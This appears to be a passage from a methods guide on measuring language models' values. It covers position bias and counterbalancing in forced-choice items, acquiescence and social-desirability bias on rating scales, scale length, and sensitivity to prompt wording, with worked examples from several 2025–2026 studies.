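When a model locks on some of the items, its score moves towards 50%. If it locks on 40% of the items and picks freedom on 80% of the others, its counterbalanced share is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) gives a real example from studies of whether models prefer model-written text to human-written text. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position in 72% of the comparisons involving its own product descriptions, but in 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. Its own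 descriptions therefore scored about 0.20 lower than the other models' descriptions. Among the comparisons it decided by content, the difference was 0.02.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, tested how much the order of the options matters when measuring values. They wrote 18 dilemmas, eight about trade-offs at work and ten based on Schwartz's values and on moral foundations theory, another account of what people care about. They posed these in Korean to nine models from five companies and asked for a single letter as the answer. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 in each order.

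They summarised the answers with an extremity index:

$$\text{extremity} = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18} 2\,\lvert P_i - 0.5 \rvert$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of the 40 answers to dilemma $i$ that favour the first of its two values. The index is 1 if the model always chooses the same value within each dilemma, and 0 if its answers to every dilemma split evenly between the two values. In one dilemma, Claude Fable 5 chose the first value 93% of the time, which contributes 0.86 to the sum. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, which split its choices evenly between the two values and contributes 0.

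Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if the model chose the same letter most often in both orders. The table shows the results and the highest extremity a model could reach if its locked dilemmas contributed nothing.

| Model | Locked dilemmas (of 18) | Highest possible extremity | Measured extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
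| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Grok-3 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The correlation between the share of locked dilemmas and extremity is −0.986. This looks like a striking discovery, but it is largely built in, as Won and colleagues point out themselves. Both figures come from the same answers, and a fully locked dilemma has an even split by definition. If every model locked completely on some dilemmas and always chose the same value on the others, the correlation would be exactly −1, whatever the models' values were. (DeepSeek slightly exceeds its limit because it answered B on about 95% of runs, not on all of them.)

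The models' behaviour on the other dilemmas is more informative. Opus had an extremity of 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where it didn't lock, and Sonnet had 0.87 on the nine where it didn't. Neither model looks neutral on these dilemmas, although leaving out the locked ones tends to raise the figures.

The rule for counting locks is also rough. With 20 answers in each order, a model that chose at random would have the same majority letter in both orders on 34% of the dilemmas, or about six of the 18. Sonnet's nine locks could therefore easily be chance, while Opus's 11 probably aren't and DeepSeek's 18 certainly aren't. A model can be locked on a letter and still prefer one value. If it picks value 1 in 90% of runs when that is option A and in 45% when it is option B, its majority letter is A in both orders, yet it chooses value 1 in 67.5% of runs overall.

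A model that chose at random would rarely split 40 answers exactly 20 to 20, so its extremity would be about 0.125 on average. DeepSeek's was well below this, at 0.06. Its answers were more evenly balanced than chance would usually make them, which already suggests a lock.

### How access changed the result

Won and colleagues tested the Claude models first through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program, then directly through Anthropic's API, and finally through the API with reasoning switched on at maximum effort. Opus 4.8's extremity rose from 0.34 to 0.66 and then stayed about the same, at 0.64. The share of locked dilemmas fell from 0.61 to 0.39 and then to 0.22.

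They describe this as a progression towards more reasoning, but reasoning was off in the first two conditions, so the jump in extremity came from the change of program. Switching on reasoning unlocked three more dilemmas, though Opus still reasoned on only 17.6% of the runs.

The program may matter because it adds instructions that the researchers don't see. When they added a general set of agent instructions to the direct interface, Opus's choice shares changed by 0.17 on average. The instructions also eliminated its refusals, which had been about 10% of its answers through that interface. But adding them didn't reproduce the results from Claude Code, so the exact cause of the low reading is still unknown.

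DeepSeek changed even more. Its extremity rose from 0.06, when it was run through a program that left it little room to reason, to 0.63 with reasoning on, and its locked dilemmas fell from 18 to four. An auditor who chose the first setting to save money would have reported that the model was neutral.

Models don't always need more reasoning to avoid locking, though. Claude Opus 5, a later model, locked on at most one of the 18 dilemmas in English, even at the two lowest effort settings, where it never reasoned. In Korean, with reasoning at maximum effort, it locked on three dilemmas and Opus 4.8 locked on four.

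Won and colleagues don't treat the higher readings as the models' true values. They recommend publishing the share of locked items next to every extremity score and not interpreting a low score until a lock is unlikely. Disagreements between models are more reliable, because a locked model scores near 50% and so can't appear to favour the opposite value from another model. For example, GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 favoured opposite values on ten of the 18 dilemmas, and neither was close to an even split on those ten.

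### Bias or indifference

Mazeika and colleagues instead interpret position lock as an expression of indifference. They argue that a model without a preference must still answer a forced choice, and that it has learned to do so with a strategy like "always pick A". In their data, GPT-4o tended to default to A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to B. On this view, the even split that counterbalancing produces correctly reflects the model's indifference.

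The paper's best example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, regardless of which option came first. With $3,000 on offer, it answered A in both orders. The model was clearly responding to the content, and it chose by letter only when the two options were close in value.

However, a model can still prefer one option when the choice is close. In the logistic model above, the letter determines which answer is more likely whenever the preference $s$ is smaller in magnitude than the pull $b$. GPT-4o could slightly prefer the car to $3,000 and still answer A in both orders. A stronger pull can hide larger preferences, and if the model picks the same letter every time, the average over both orders is 50% for each option, whatever the model prefers.

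Mazeika and colleagues also found that their utility models predicted new choices much better when they averaged over both orders, which they count as strong evidence for indifference. But averaging removes the letter bias whether it comes from indifference or error, so it would improve the predictions just as much either way.

Won and colleagues' results are difficult to explain by indifference alone. DeepSeek would have had to be indifferent on all 18 dilemmas when accessed through one program but have clear preferences on most of them through another. The model may form its preferences only while it reasons, but "neutral" would then describe it in one setting and couldn't be generalized to others.

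The summary comparisons by Zarei and colleagues partly test whether models lock because they are indifferent. If so, they should answer "equal" when the prompt allows it. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never did. With the article first, it gave that answer in only one of 1,200 pairs, although the share of its choices that depended on order was 53% without the "equal" option and 70% with it. The other three models used the option, and outright reversals mostly became rarer. But these models often answered "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other, so total disagreement between the orders rose in six of the eight combinations of model and layout.

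The pairs on which order decided were barely more similar in content than the rest (0.876 against 0.868, where 1 means identical), although one might also expect order to decide mainly when summaries are hard to tell apart. Zarei and colleagues conclude that models fall back on position when they can't find a clear difference in quality. This is close to the indifference view, but it allows for differences that the model failed to notice. Having the models first write an analysis of each summary and also letting them answer "equal" reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with using neither measure. Summaries with similar text can still differ in quality, and judging summaries may differ from weighing values. On value questions, Mahajan and colleagues found very high rates of neutral answers, which makes widespread indifference more plausible there.

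Four tests would help separate indifference from a lock that hides a preference or ignores the content:

- Change one option in steps. For the woman of 70, the number of falls could go from none to six. An indifferent model should switch after a small change, while a model that ignores the options will stay locked throughout.
- Add items with an obvious answer in the same format. A model that answers B in both orders even here isn't using the content.
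- Add a neutral option and show it with both orders. An indifferent model should choose it both times, although a cautious model might do so too.
- Repeat the locked items through another program or with reasoning on. If the same preference appears each time, the lock was probably hiding it. If the model's choices differ from one setting to the next, it probably had no firm preference.

Models' choices can also be inconsistent for reasons other than position. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that models' choices depart from a single noisy ranking even when the prompt and the order of the options stay fixed. Averaging over both orders can't remove these inconsistencies.

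### Swapping the order or drawing more samples

Counterbalancing doubles the number of runs in a benchmark that asks each question once. If researchers already repeat every item, they can use each order for half of the runs without adding more.

In the earlier example, 30 runs with value 1 as option A would give an estimate of about 90%, with a standard error of 5.5 points. This estimate is 20 points too high, and more runs in the same order would reduce the standard error without correcting it. Fifteen runs in each order would give about 70%, with a standard error of 7.5 points. If the model has no position bias, splitting the runs does not increase the standard error.

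The difference is larger for a whole benchmark. Suppose 224 items all behaved like the one in the example. Asking each item once in each order takes 448 answers and gives an average with a standard error of about 2 points. Asking each item 30 times in a single order takes 6,720 answers, and the average is still off by 20 points.

A model can also give consistent answers when a prompt is repeated and still be sensitive to the order of the options. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a replication of political science studies, repeating 493 comparisons produced the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the two statements changed the winner in 8.8% of the comparisons in one study and 8.5% in another. In the second study, the changes went in both directions and left almost no average bias. The swap had little effect on the final scores, which correlated at 0.982 between the two orders.

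Swapping the order also did slightly better in direct comparisons that used the same number of samples. Didenko and colleagues cite results from *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), in which GPT-4's agreement with human judges was 60.9% with six samples in one order and 62.5% with the six divided between both orders. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%.

Xu and colleagues compared ten gradings that varied the order of the options with ten that kept it fixed. Varying the order matched human ratings better in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and was not clearly worse in any of the others. Random orders did about as well as perfectly balanced ones. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%.

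For items with more than two options, showing every order quickly becomes impractical. Four options have 24 orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Rotating the list so that each option appears once in every position takes only four runs for four options and ten runs for ten, and a handful of random orders may be enough.

Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, called PriDe. They rotate the options on a small sample of items, perhaps 5%, to estimate how strongly each letter attracts the model. They then divide this out of the probabilities for the remaining items. If a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and the estimated pull of the letters is 0.7 and 0.3, the corrected probability of A is

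$$\frac{0.8/0.7}{0.8/0.7 + 0.2/0.3} = 0.63$$

PriDe assumes that the bias is similar across items. This held fairly well in the paper's exam data, even between subjects. The assumption is riskier for value benchmarks that mix several roles or answer formats, because the direction of the bias can change with the format. PriDe also needs answer probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, or many samples instead. For two-option items, it saves less than half of the computation needed to show every item in both orders, so designers should usually show both orders and publish the results for each separately.

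## Rating scales: the habit of agreeing and the pull of the respectable answer

Unlike a forced choice, a rating scale lets a model rate every value highly. Rozen and colleagues used a revised Schwartz questionnaire with 57 short portraits of fictional people, such as someone who finds it important to look after those close to them. The models answered on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Han and colleagues used the same kind of scale in Value Portrait.

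A high rating may mean that the model favours the value. It may also mean that the model tends to give high ratings whatever the statement says, which is a response bias. Or the model may be giving the answer that makes the best impression, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Statements worded in opposite directions can reveal the response bias, but detecting socially desirable responding needs a different design.

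### Statements worded in both directions

Suppose a model rates statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and one statement is that a woman of 70 who has fallen twice should decide for herself where she lives. Agreeing raises the model's score for freedom, so this is a forward-keyed item. A reverse-keyed item might be that her family should decide. A model that favours freedom should agree with the first and disagree with the second. If it agrees with both, at least one of the ratings reflects something other than its view of freedom.

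Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each rating $x$ as a combination of trait, bias and noise:

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta$ is the trait, $b$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The key $k$ is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The trait therefore moves the two kinds of rating in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. If $F$ is the model's mean rating of the forward items and $R$ its mean rating of the reverse-keyed items, then

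$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

Suppose the forward mean is 4.2 and the reverse mean is 3.6:

$$\hat\theta = 3 + \frac{4.2 - 3.6}{2} = 3.3, \qquad \hat b = \frac{4.2 + 3.6}{2} - 3 = 0.9$$

The model leans slightly towards freedom and strongly towards agreeing. Forward items alone would have suggested a clear commitment to freedom (4.2), and reverse-keyed items alone a mild preference against it (6 − 3.6 = 2.4). The calculation resembles counterbalancing, where half the difference between the two orders gives the position effect.

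The estimates assume that forward and reverse-keyed statements are equally extreme. If the second statement only said that the family should have a say, someone who cares a lot about freedom could agree with both, and the formula would produce a bias estimate where there is no bias. Meyer and colleagues leave such differences between items out of their model. These differences matter less in comparisons of many respondents on the same items, because they shift everyone's estimate by about the same amount.

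### 56 models and two human samples

Meyer and colleagues applied this model to 29 instruments, each measuring one trait. Five were scales from a 300-item inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other 24 measured risk preference, some with questionnaires and some with tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

They tested 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. In the main run, they presented each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people on the personality inventory and 1,507 people on the risk instruments.

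If respondents differ mainly in a trait, those who give higher average ratings to forward-keyed items give lower ones to reverse-keyed items, so the two averages are negatively correlated. The correlation is positive if respondents differ mainly in response bias. On the five personality traits, it was between −0.69 and −0.82 in people and between +0.61 and +0.81 in models.

The model of trait and bias turns this correlation $\rho$ into the share of the systematic differences between respondents that comes from bias:

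$$\text{bias share} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism, the correlation was +0.68 in models and −0.82 in people, so bias accounted for 84% of the differences between models and 9% of those between people. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of those between people.

Five of the models gave the same number to every item in the inventory, as the smallest GPT-2 had nearly done in the earlier study. Leaving them out lowers the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74, which by the same formula still gives a bias share of 78% to 87%. Trouble with negated statements didn't cause the pattern either, since using only the reverse-keyed items without a negation hardly changed the correlations.

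These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that 81% to 90% of any one model's rating is bias. If training had made every model equally agreeable, the models would hardly differ in that trait, and bias would explain most of the remaining differences. Such training probably isn't the whole explanation, because it should have pushed agreeableness well above the midpoint of the scale, but the estimated traits clustered near the midpoint.

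Most of the models were also fairly small and open. Among these, larger models were only slightly less biased. On the instruments that have both kinds of items, the average bias was 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open ones. It was 0.09 for the average human profile, but averaging over thousands of people cancels much of their individual bias. Compared with the typical person, the proprietary models had about the same bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to determine how much of the difference between frontier models is bias.

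### Which way models lean

The phrase "habit of agreeing" comes from research on people, who tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content. Models are less uniform. Meyer and colleagues found that some leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, which is evidence against a simple explanation based on flattery.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) reports instead that models generally tended to answer "no" in English. He gave five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. In a neutral version, the models chose between "valid" and "void". In other versions, they answered yes or no when asked whether they agreed that the clause was valid, or whether they disagreed.

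Braun counts "no" as over-represented if a model gives it more often than it answered "void" in the neutral version. This baseline suits the question about agreeing, where "no" means void. In the question about disagreeing, however, "no" means valid, so a consistent model should answer "no" as often as it answered "valid" in the neutral version. All five models did so less often. The neutral version is also an uncertain baseline because it always listed "valid" first, and models may have favored the first option.

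The two yes/no versions form a forward and a reverse-keyed item, so a fairer test is to average their shares of "yes". Without a bias towards either word, the average should be 50%. The following figures come from Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions:

| Model | "Yes" when asked whether it agrees | "Yes" when asked whether it disagrees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
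| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this measure, four of the five models leaned towards "yes", while GPT-4o barely leaned either way. The result could still reflect trouble with "disagree", and legal classification is very different from answering questions about values. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

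*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong biases towards "yes" in some current models and towards "no" in others, including reasoning models. A designer therefore can't correct for response bias by subtracting the same amount from every model's score. It is also unsafe to estimate a model's bias with one questionnaire and subtract it from scores on another, because Meyer and colleagues found that the bias was more stable within one inventory or type of task than between types.

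### Why a high Cronbach's alpha can mislead

Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently respondents answer items that are meant to measure the same thing. For $k$ items with an average correlation $\bar r$ between them, after the researchers have flipped the ratings of the reverse-keyed items, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k - 1)\bar r}$$

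Ten items with an average correlation of 0.6 have an alpha of 0.94, which most psychologists would regard as excellent. But alpha doesn't show what the items have in common. A group of models that differ only in how readily they agree will also produce strongly correlated ratings if all the items are forward-keyed.

Suppose that this bias causes 60% of the variance in every rating, noise causes the other 40%, and the models don't differ in the trait at all. The number of reverse-keyed items then determines alpha:

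| Reverse-keyed items out of 10 | Average correlation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 5 | −0.07 | −1.67 |

If the 60% came from a real trait instead, alpha would be 0.94 in every row. One or two reverse-keyed items therefore give little protection, because an alpha of 0.85 would still count as good reliability in most studies.

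Meyer and colleagues' results look much like the first and last rows. On instruments with no or almost no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation across models was 0.61 and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero and alpha was sometimes negative, reaching −0.52 on one task. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. In people, this correlation was only −0.41, and their answers stayed consistent on balanced instruments.

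The pattern persisted when the researchers showed models the preceding items, read the answers from probabilities or reversed the scale for every item. Reversing the scale for every item doesn't help because the bias still shifts all the ratings in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing it for only half of the items, which might separate the trait from the bias without rewriting the items, but they haven't tested this.

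### From personality to values

This study measured personality and risk preference, and Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other subjects. Value questionnaires probably produce some response bias as well, because they use the same kind of scale and the bias appeared in both areas tested. It was larger for risk (0.51) than for personality (0.30), perhaps because models have seen more personality tests in training, so its size in value questionnaires is hard to predict.

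Schwartz's portraits are especially vulnerable to agreement bias because they describe what is important to a person, so agreement counts in favour of a value. Suppose a model with a bias of 0.9 rates benevolence at 5.4 and power at 3.9. Both scores are 0.9 too high, which would distort a comparison with another model's benevolence score. The gap of 1.5 between the two values is still correct because the bias cancels out. Researchers can therefore subtract a model's average rating over all items from its score on each value. However, this removes the information about absolute strength that made the rating scale attractive, and the scores then have a constant sum, as in a forced choice.

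Subtracting a model's average rating removes the bias only if the bias is the same for every value. This is doubtful for a model that already rates most statements near the top of the scale, because the bias can't raise a rating above the maximum. Subtraction does give a flat profile to a model that rates every statement the same, so its ratings are unlikely to be mistaken for strong values.

Reverse-keyed value items would preserve the absolute scores, but they are harder to write than reverse-keyed personality items. A statement in favour of security can't serve as a reverse-keyed freedom item, since someone may value both. "Freedom is not important" is a correct reversal, but almost everyone would reject it. The statement that the family should decide for the woman of 70 is more useful, although it also measures attitudes to family duty.

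Some existing benchmarks contain items that could help detect the habit of agreeing. ValueBench includes statements that count against a dimension, and Value Portrait includes some answers that correlate negatively with a value among human raters, which researchers could treat as reverse-keyed. They would then have to report the means for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately, because a single score hides the difference between them.

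### When the respectable answer looks like a trait

Reverse-keyed items do not reveal socially desirable responding. A model that always gives the respectable answer will agree that it cares about others and disagree that it insults people. It will then get a very high estimate for agreeableness and zero for response bias, the same scores as a model that behaves agreeably. Meyer and colleagues note that socially desirable responding in their data would likewise appear as a difference in traits.

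An early sign of the problem was that some models answered differently when a personality test was easier to recognise. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) describes an experiment in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rated Big Five statements in batches of varying size. As the batches grew, the models' scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait, most noticeably for GPT-4. According to PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*, scores differed by more than one standard deviation of human scores between one question at a time and 20.

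Recognising the test is a plausible explanation, but in a larger batch a model can also see its earlier answers. After rating itself as kind and reliable on a few items, it may give similar ratings on the rest to stay consistent. Adding unrelated questions to a single personality item would help separate the effect of recognising the test from that of a longer conversation.

Survey researchers can make people more candid by promising anonymity, persuading them that a device will detect lies, or adding random noise to the answers so that no single one is incriminating. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), a study of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, points out that these methods can reach a language model only as additional text in the prompt. A model has no reputation to protect in the ordinary sense, so it's unclear why a promise of anonymity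 should make it more candid.

### Honest answers against the best impression

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far models' answers shift when the models are told to look good. They wrote 50 fictional characters with known Big Five profiles and had nine models, three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, answer as each character. The models answered under two instructions, one to answer honestly and the other to make a really good impression.

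In one format, the models rated 60 statements one at a time on a seven-point scale. In the other, they saw the same statements in 30 pairs and indicated which statement in each pair described them better and by how much.

The two statements in a pair measured different traits but were almost equally desirable. To match them, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each statement's desirability 30 times on a scale from 1 to 9. "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both scored 9.00, while "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself" scored 1.00 and 1.02. The largest gap within any pair was 0.18, so an instruction to look good gives a model little help in choosing between the two statements.

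Okada and colleagues estimated the trait scores with a statistical model for each format and measured the effect of the instruction as

$$d_z = \frac{\text{average change in the score}}{\text{standard deviation of the changes}}$$

They set the sign so that a positive value always means a change in the desirable direction. If the characters' agreeableness rises by 0.4 on average and the standard deviation of the rises is 0.5, $d_z$ is 0.8.

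With single ratings, scores moved in the desirable direction for all nine models on all five traits, and the effect averaged over the traits was above 0.5 for most models. With matched pairs, this average was smaller for every model and typically below 0.5. Many effects on individual traits were close to zero, though some models still shifted noticeably.

The pairs recovered the characters' known profiles somewhat less well than single ratings did. Okada and colleagues correlated the estimated traits with the intended ones, treating 0.5 as the lowest acceptable correlation and 0.7 as strong. Most models stayed above 0.5 with pairs, but their correlations were often higher with single ratings. Part of the loss may be due to the smaller amount of data, since 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

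The effects with single ratings are comparable in size to those in studies where people are told to fake their answers on a personality test. This comparison is of limited use because $d_z$ can also be large when a change is small but very uniform. If one model plays all 50 characters, its changes may well be more uniform than those of 50 different people.

### What matched pairs can miss

The comparison of instructions measures how easily a questionnaire can be faked, which may differ from how far a model leans towards respectable answers without being asked to. Both of the paper's measures could miss such a lean if it is constant. Suppose a model always makes its characters one point more agreeable than they should be. The extra point is present under both instructions, so it disappears from the difference between them. It also leaves the correlation with the known profiles unchanged, because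 adding a constant to every score doesn't affect a correlation.

The design of the pairs also explains part of their success. If we count calmness as the good end of neuroticism, both statements in each of the 30 pairs point to the good end of their traits, or both point to the bad end. When a character improves on all five traits by the same amount, both statements in a pair become more accurate or less accurate together, so the answers hardly change. The format can therefore barely detect general improvement, whether the model is faking it or the character really is better. This probably also contributes to the weaker recovery of the known profiles.

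This is a real loss for a personality test, but a much smaller one for a value benchmark, which mainly has to identify which values a model puts first. Matched pairs therefore seem better suited to values than to the traits Okada and colleagues designed them for.

In an earlier study, *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave six models both rating scales and forced-choice pairs. Okada and colleagues report that forced choice distinguished better between the models and was less sensitive to temperature. But if the statements in a pair are not matched for how respectable they sound, a model can still pick the more respectable one, and the same is true of two-option value items. If raters think that moving the 70-year-old woman to a residence sounds responsible and leaving her in her flat sounds careless, a model may choose the residence only because it sounds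 more responsible.

Designers could ask people to rate how good an impression each option makes, then rewrite the pairs whose ratings are far apart. There is some support for using language models as raters, as Okada and colleagues did, since the models' ratings of 100 adjectives correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. However, describing someone as calm is much less controversial than putting family duty above personal freedom. Cultures differ on whether duty or freedom is more respectable, and Okada and colleagues recommend checking the ratings again for each new culture and subject.

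Desirability may also not always be a distortion. Schwartz defines values as desirable goals, so someone who values benevolence will find the benevolent option more attractive. Matching removes only the desirability that raters agree on and leaves room for individual preferences. And if a developer has trained a model to be considerate, a considerate answer may describe it accurately. Whether it does depends on how the model behaves outside the questionnaire. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) found large differences between eight open models' ratings and their likely responses to users, which a later section covers.

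### How many points the scale should have

In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) tested rating scales with 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They took 158 questions about gender from OpinionQA and turned each answer option into a statement for the models to rate. Each scale came in two versions, one in which high numbers meant agreement and one in which they meant disagreement.

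Results from the two-point scales were clearly further from the answers of the American public. With four or more points, the results were fairly stable, and extra points brought little benefit. The direction of the numbering mattered less than the length of the scale, although reversing the numbering had a large effect on Llama 3.1 8B when there were only two points. Mistral 7B occasionally answered "3" on the two-point scale to indicate no difference.

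Two-point scales make the results worse partly because of how the ratings are scored. Merzlyakova and colleagues converted each rating to a number from 0 to 1, averaged it over ten runs and rescaled the averages for each question to add up to 1. On a four-point scale, mild disagreement with an option becomes 0.33, so the option keeps a share of the total. On a two-point scale it becomes 0, the same as complete rejection.

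This scoring can also make a response bias look like agreement with the public. If a model rates all four options of a question 4 out of 5, each gets a share of 25%. These even shares may be closer to the answers of a divided public than those of a model that always picks one option, even though the first model hasn't distinguished between the options. All three models came closer to the public with ratings than with multiple choice. Mistral 7B went from the closest of the three to the furthest away, while Gemma 3 12B went from the furthest to the closest. Merzlyakova and colleagues attribute the smaller distances partly to the averaging and warn against reading them as better modelling of opinion.

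A second dataset in the same study, BBQ, shows that averages can hide strong ratings. BBQ tests for social stereotypes by asking questions about short stories, some of which don't contain enough information to answer them. For these stories, the models rated statements such as "The boy is bad at math" and the corresponding statement about the girl. Gemma's average bias was almost exactly zero, yet 24.4% of its ratings leaned strongly towards the stereotype, and about as many leaned strongly the other way.

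Merzlyakova and colleagues describe this as stereotyping in both directions that cancels out. But a model that strongly disagrees with both statements would produce the same pattern, because one rejection counts as favouring the stereotype and the other as opposing it. Rejecting both is a sensible response to a story that doesn't say who is bad at maths, as the researchers partly acknowledge. It could also result from a bias towards low numbers. Including some statements that the story clearly supports would help distinguish these two explanations, since a model responding to the content should agree with them.

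A scale with four to six points seems reasonable for a value questionnaire, though larger models may respond differently. A longer scale won't remove a response bias, because a model that tends to agree can do so as easily with ten points as with five.

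## Wording, framing and language

After choosing a format, a benchmark designer still has to word each item. For example, the item about the 70-year-old woman could end with "What should her son suggest?" or "What would be a good suggestion?" If a model's answers depend on which wording is used, its score reflects the prompt as much as the model's values.

To test this, the designer writes several paraphrases and runs the benchmark once with each, keeping the options, their order, the answer format and the model's settings the same. The spread between paraphrases should be small compared with the difference that the designer wants to report. In this invented example, the figures are the freedom shares of two models under five paraphrases:

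| Paraphrase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Model B | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gap | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Each model's share varies by about 0.12 across paraphrases, twice the average gap between the models. The exact levels are therefore uncertain, and testing A with paraphrase 1 and B with paraphrase 2 would put B ahead. But A leads under every paraphrase, so their order is reliable. The reliability of a comparison depends on how much the gap varies when both models get the same wording.

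Some answers would also change without any rewording, because models answer with some randomness. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which infers models' values from their decisions about patients, rerunning the original cases changed 3% of three frontier models' decisions. Paraphrasing the cases changed fewer than 9% on average, however strong the paraphrase, so rewording accounts for at most about six percentage points.

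### Changes that alter the question

Replacing "has fallen twice" with "has had two falls" should make no difference to the item. Replacing "supervised residence" with "care home" keeps the facts but brings in other associations, which people might well respond to. If the new version adds that the woman lay on the floor for hours after her second fall, a model that now recommends the residence is responding to a new fact. Telling the model that it is her doctor also changes the situation, since a doctor has different duties from a family friend.

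If rewording a question changes a model's answer, the change counts against the benchmark's reliability only if the new wording gave no reason for it. Even logically equivalent wordings may give reasons for different answers. "Three in ten women like her fall again" and "seven in ten don't" state the same fact, but each draws attention to a different outcome. Designers can ask a few people whether two versions pose the same question, just as they ask raters which value an option expresses.

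### What paraphrasing does to the answers

Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the question that introduces each Political Compass statement, such as "What is your view on the following proposition", and kept the statements and options the same. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B answered at temperature zero, with an instruction that forced them to choose an option.

GPT-3.5 agreed under one prompt wording and disagreed under another on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

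Both models stayed in the libertarian left quarter of the compass under all ten wordings, but they moved a long way within it. Mistral went from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), a distance of 2.9 points on axes that run from −10 to 10, and GPT-3.5 moved by about 3.0 points. Röttger and colleagues point out that this is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's website in 2020, but the website placed the two men within about three points of each other. These shifts are between wordings that gave very different results, and an average over all ten would vary much less.

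Only three of the twelve earlier Political Compass studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompt. One of the three negated the statements and found that GPT-3.5 then scored much closer to the centre, as it would if it tended to agree or disagree regardless of what a statement said.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared how consistently models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered three sets of value questions and three sets of factual ones. They measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that produced a model's most common answer to a question. If nine of ten versions produce the same answer, consistency is 0.9.

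| What changed | Factual questions | Value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Some words replaced by near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Instruction paraphrased | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Layout, such as spacing and capitals | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Layout had a larger effect on value questions than any change of words, so designers should vary it too. Kamal and colleagues suggest that a factual question has a fixed answer that keeps the model's response stable, whereas on a value question the model may treat small changes as hints about how to respond. The answer options could also explain part of the difference between the two kinds of question, because a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a changed answer on a value question, and factual questions don't have neighbouring options of this kind.

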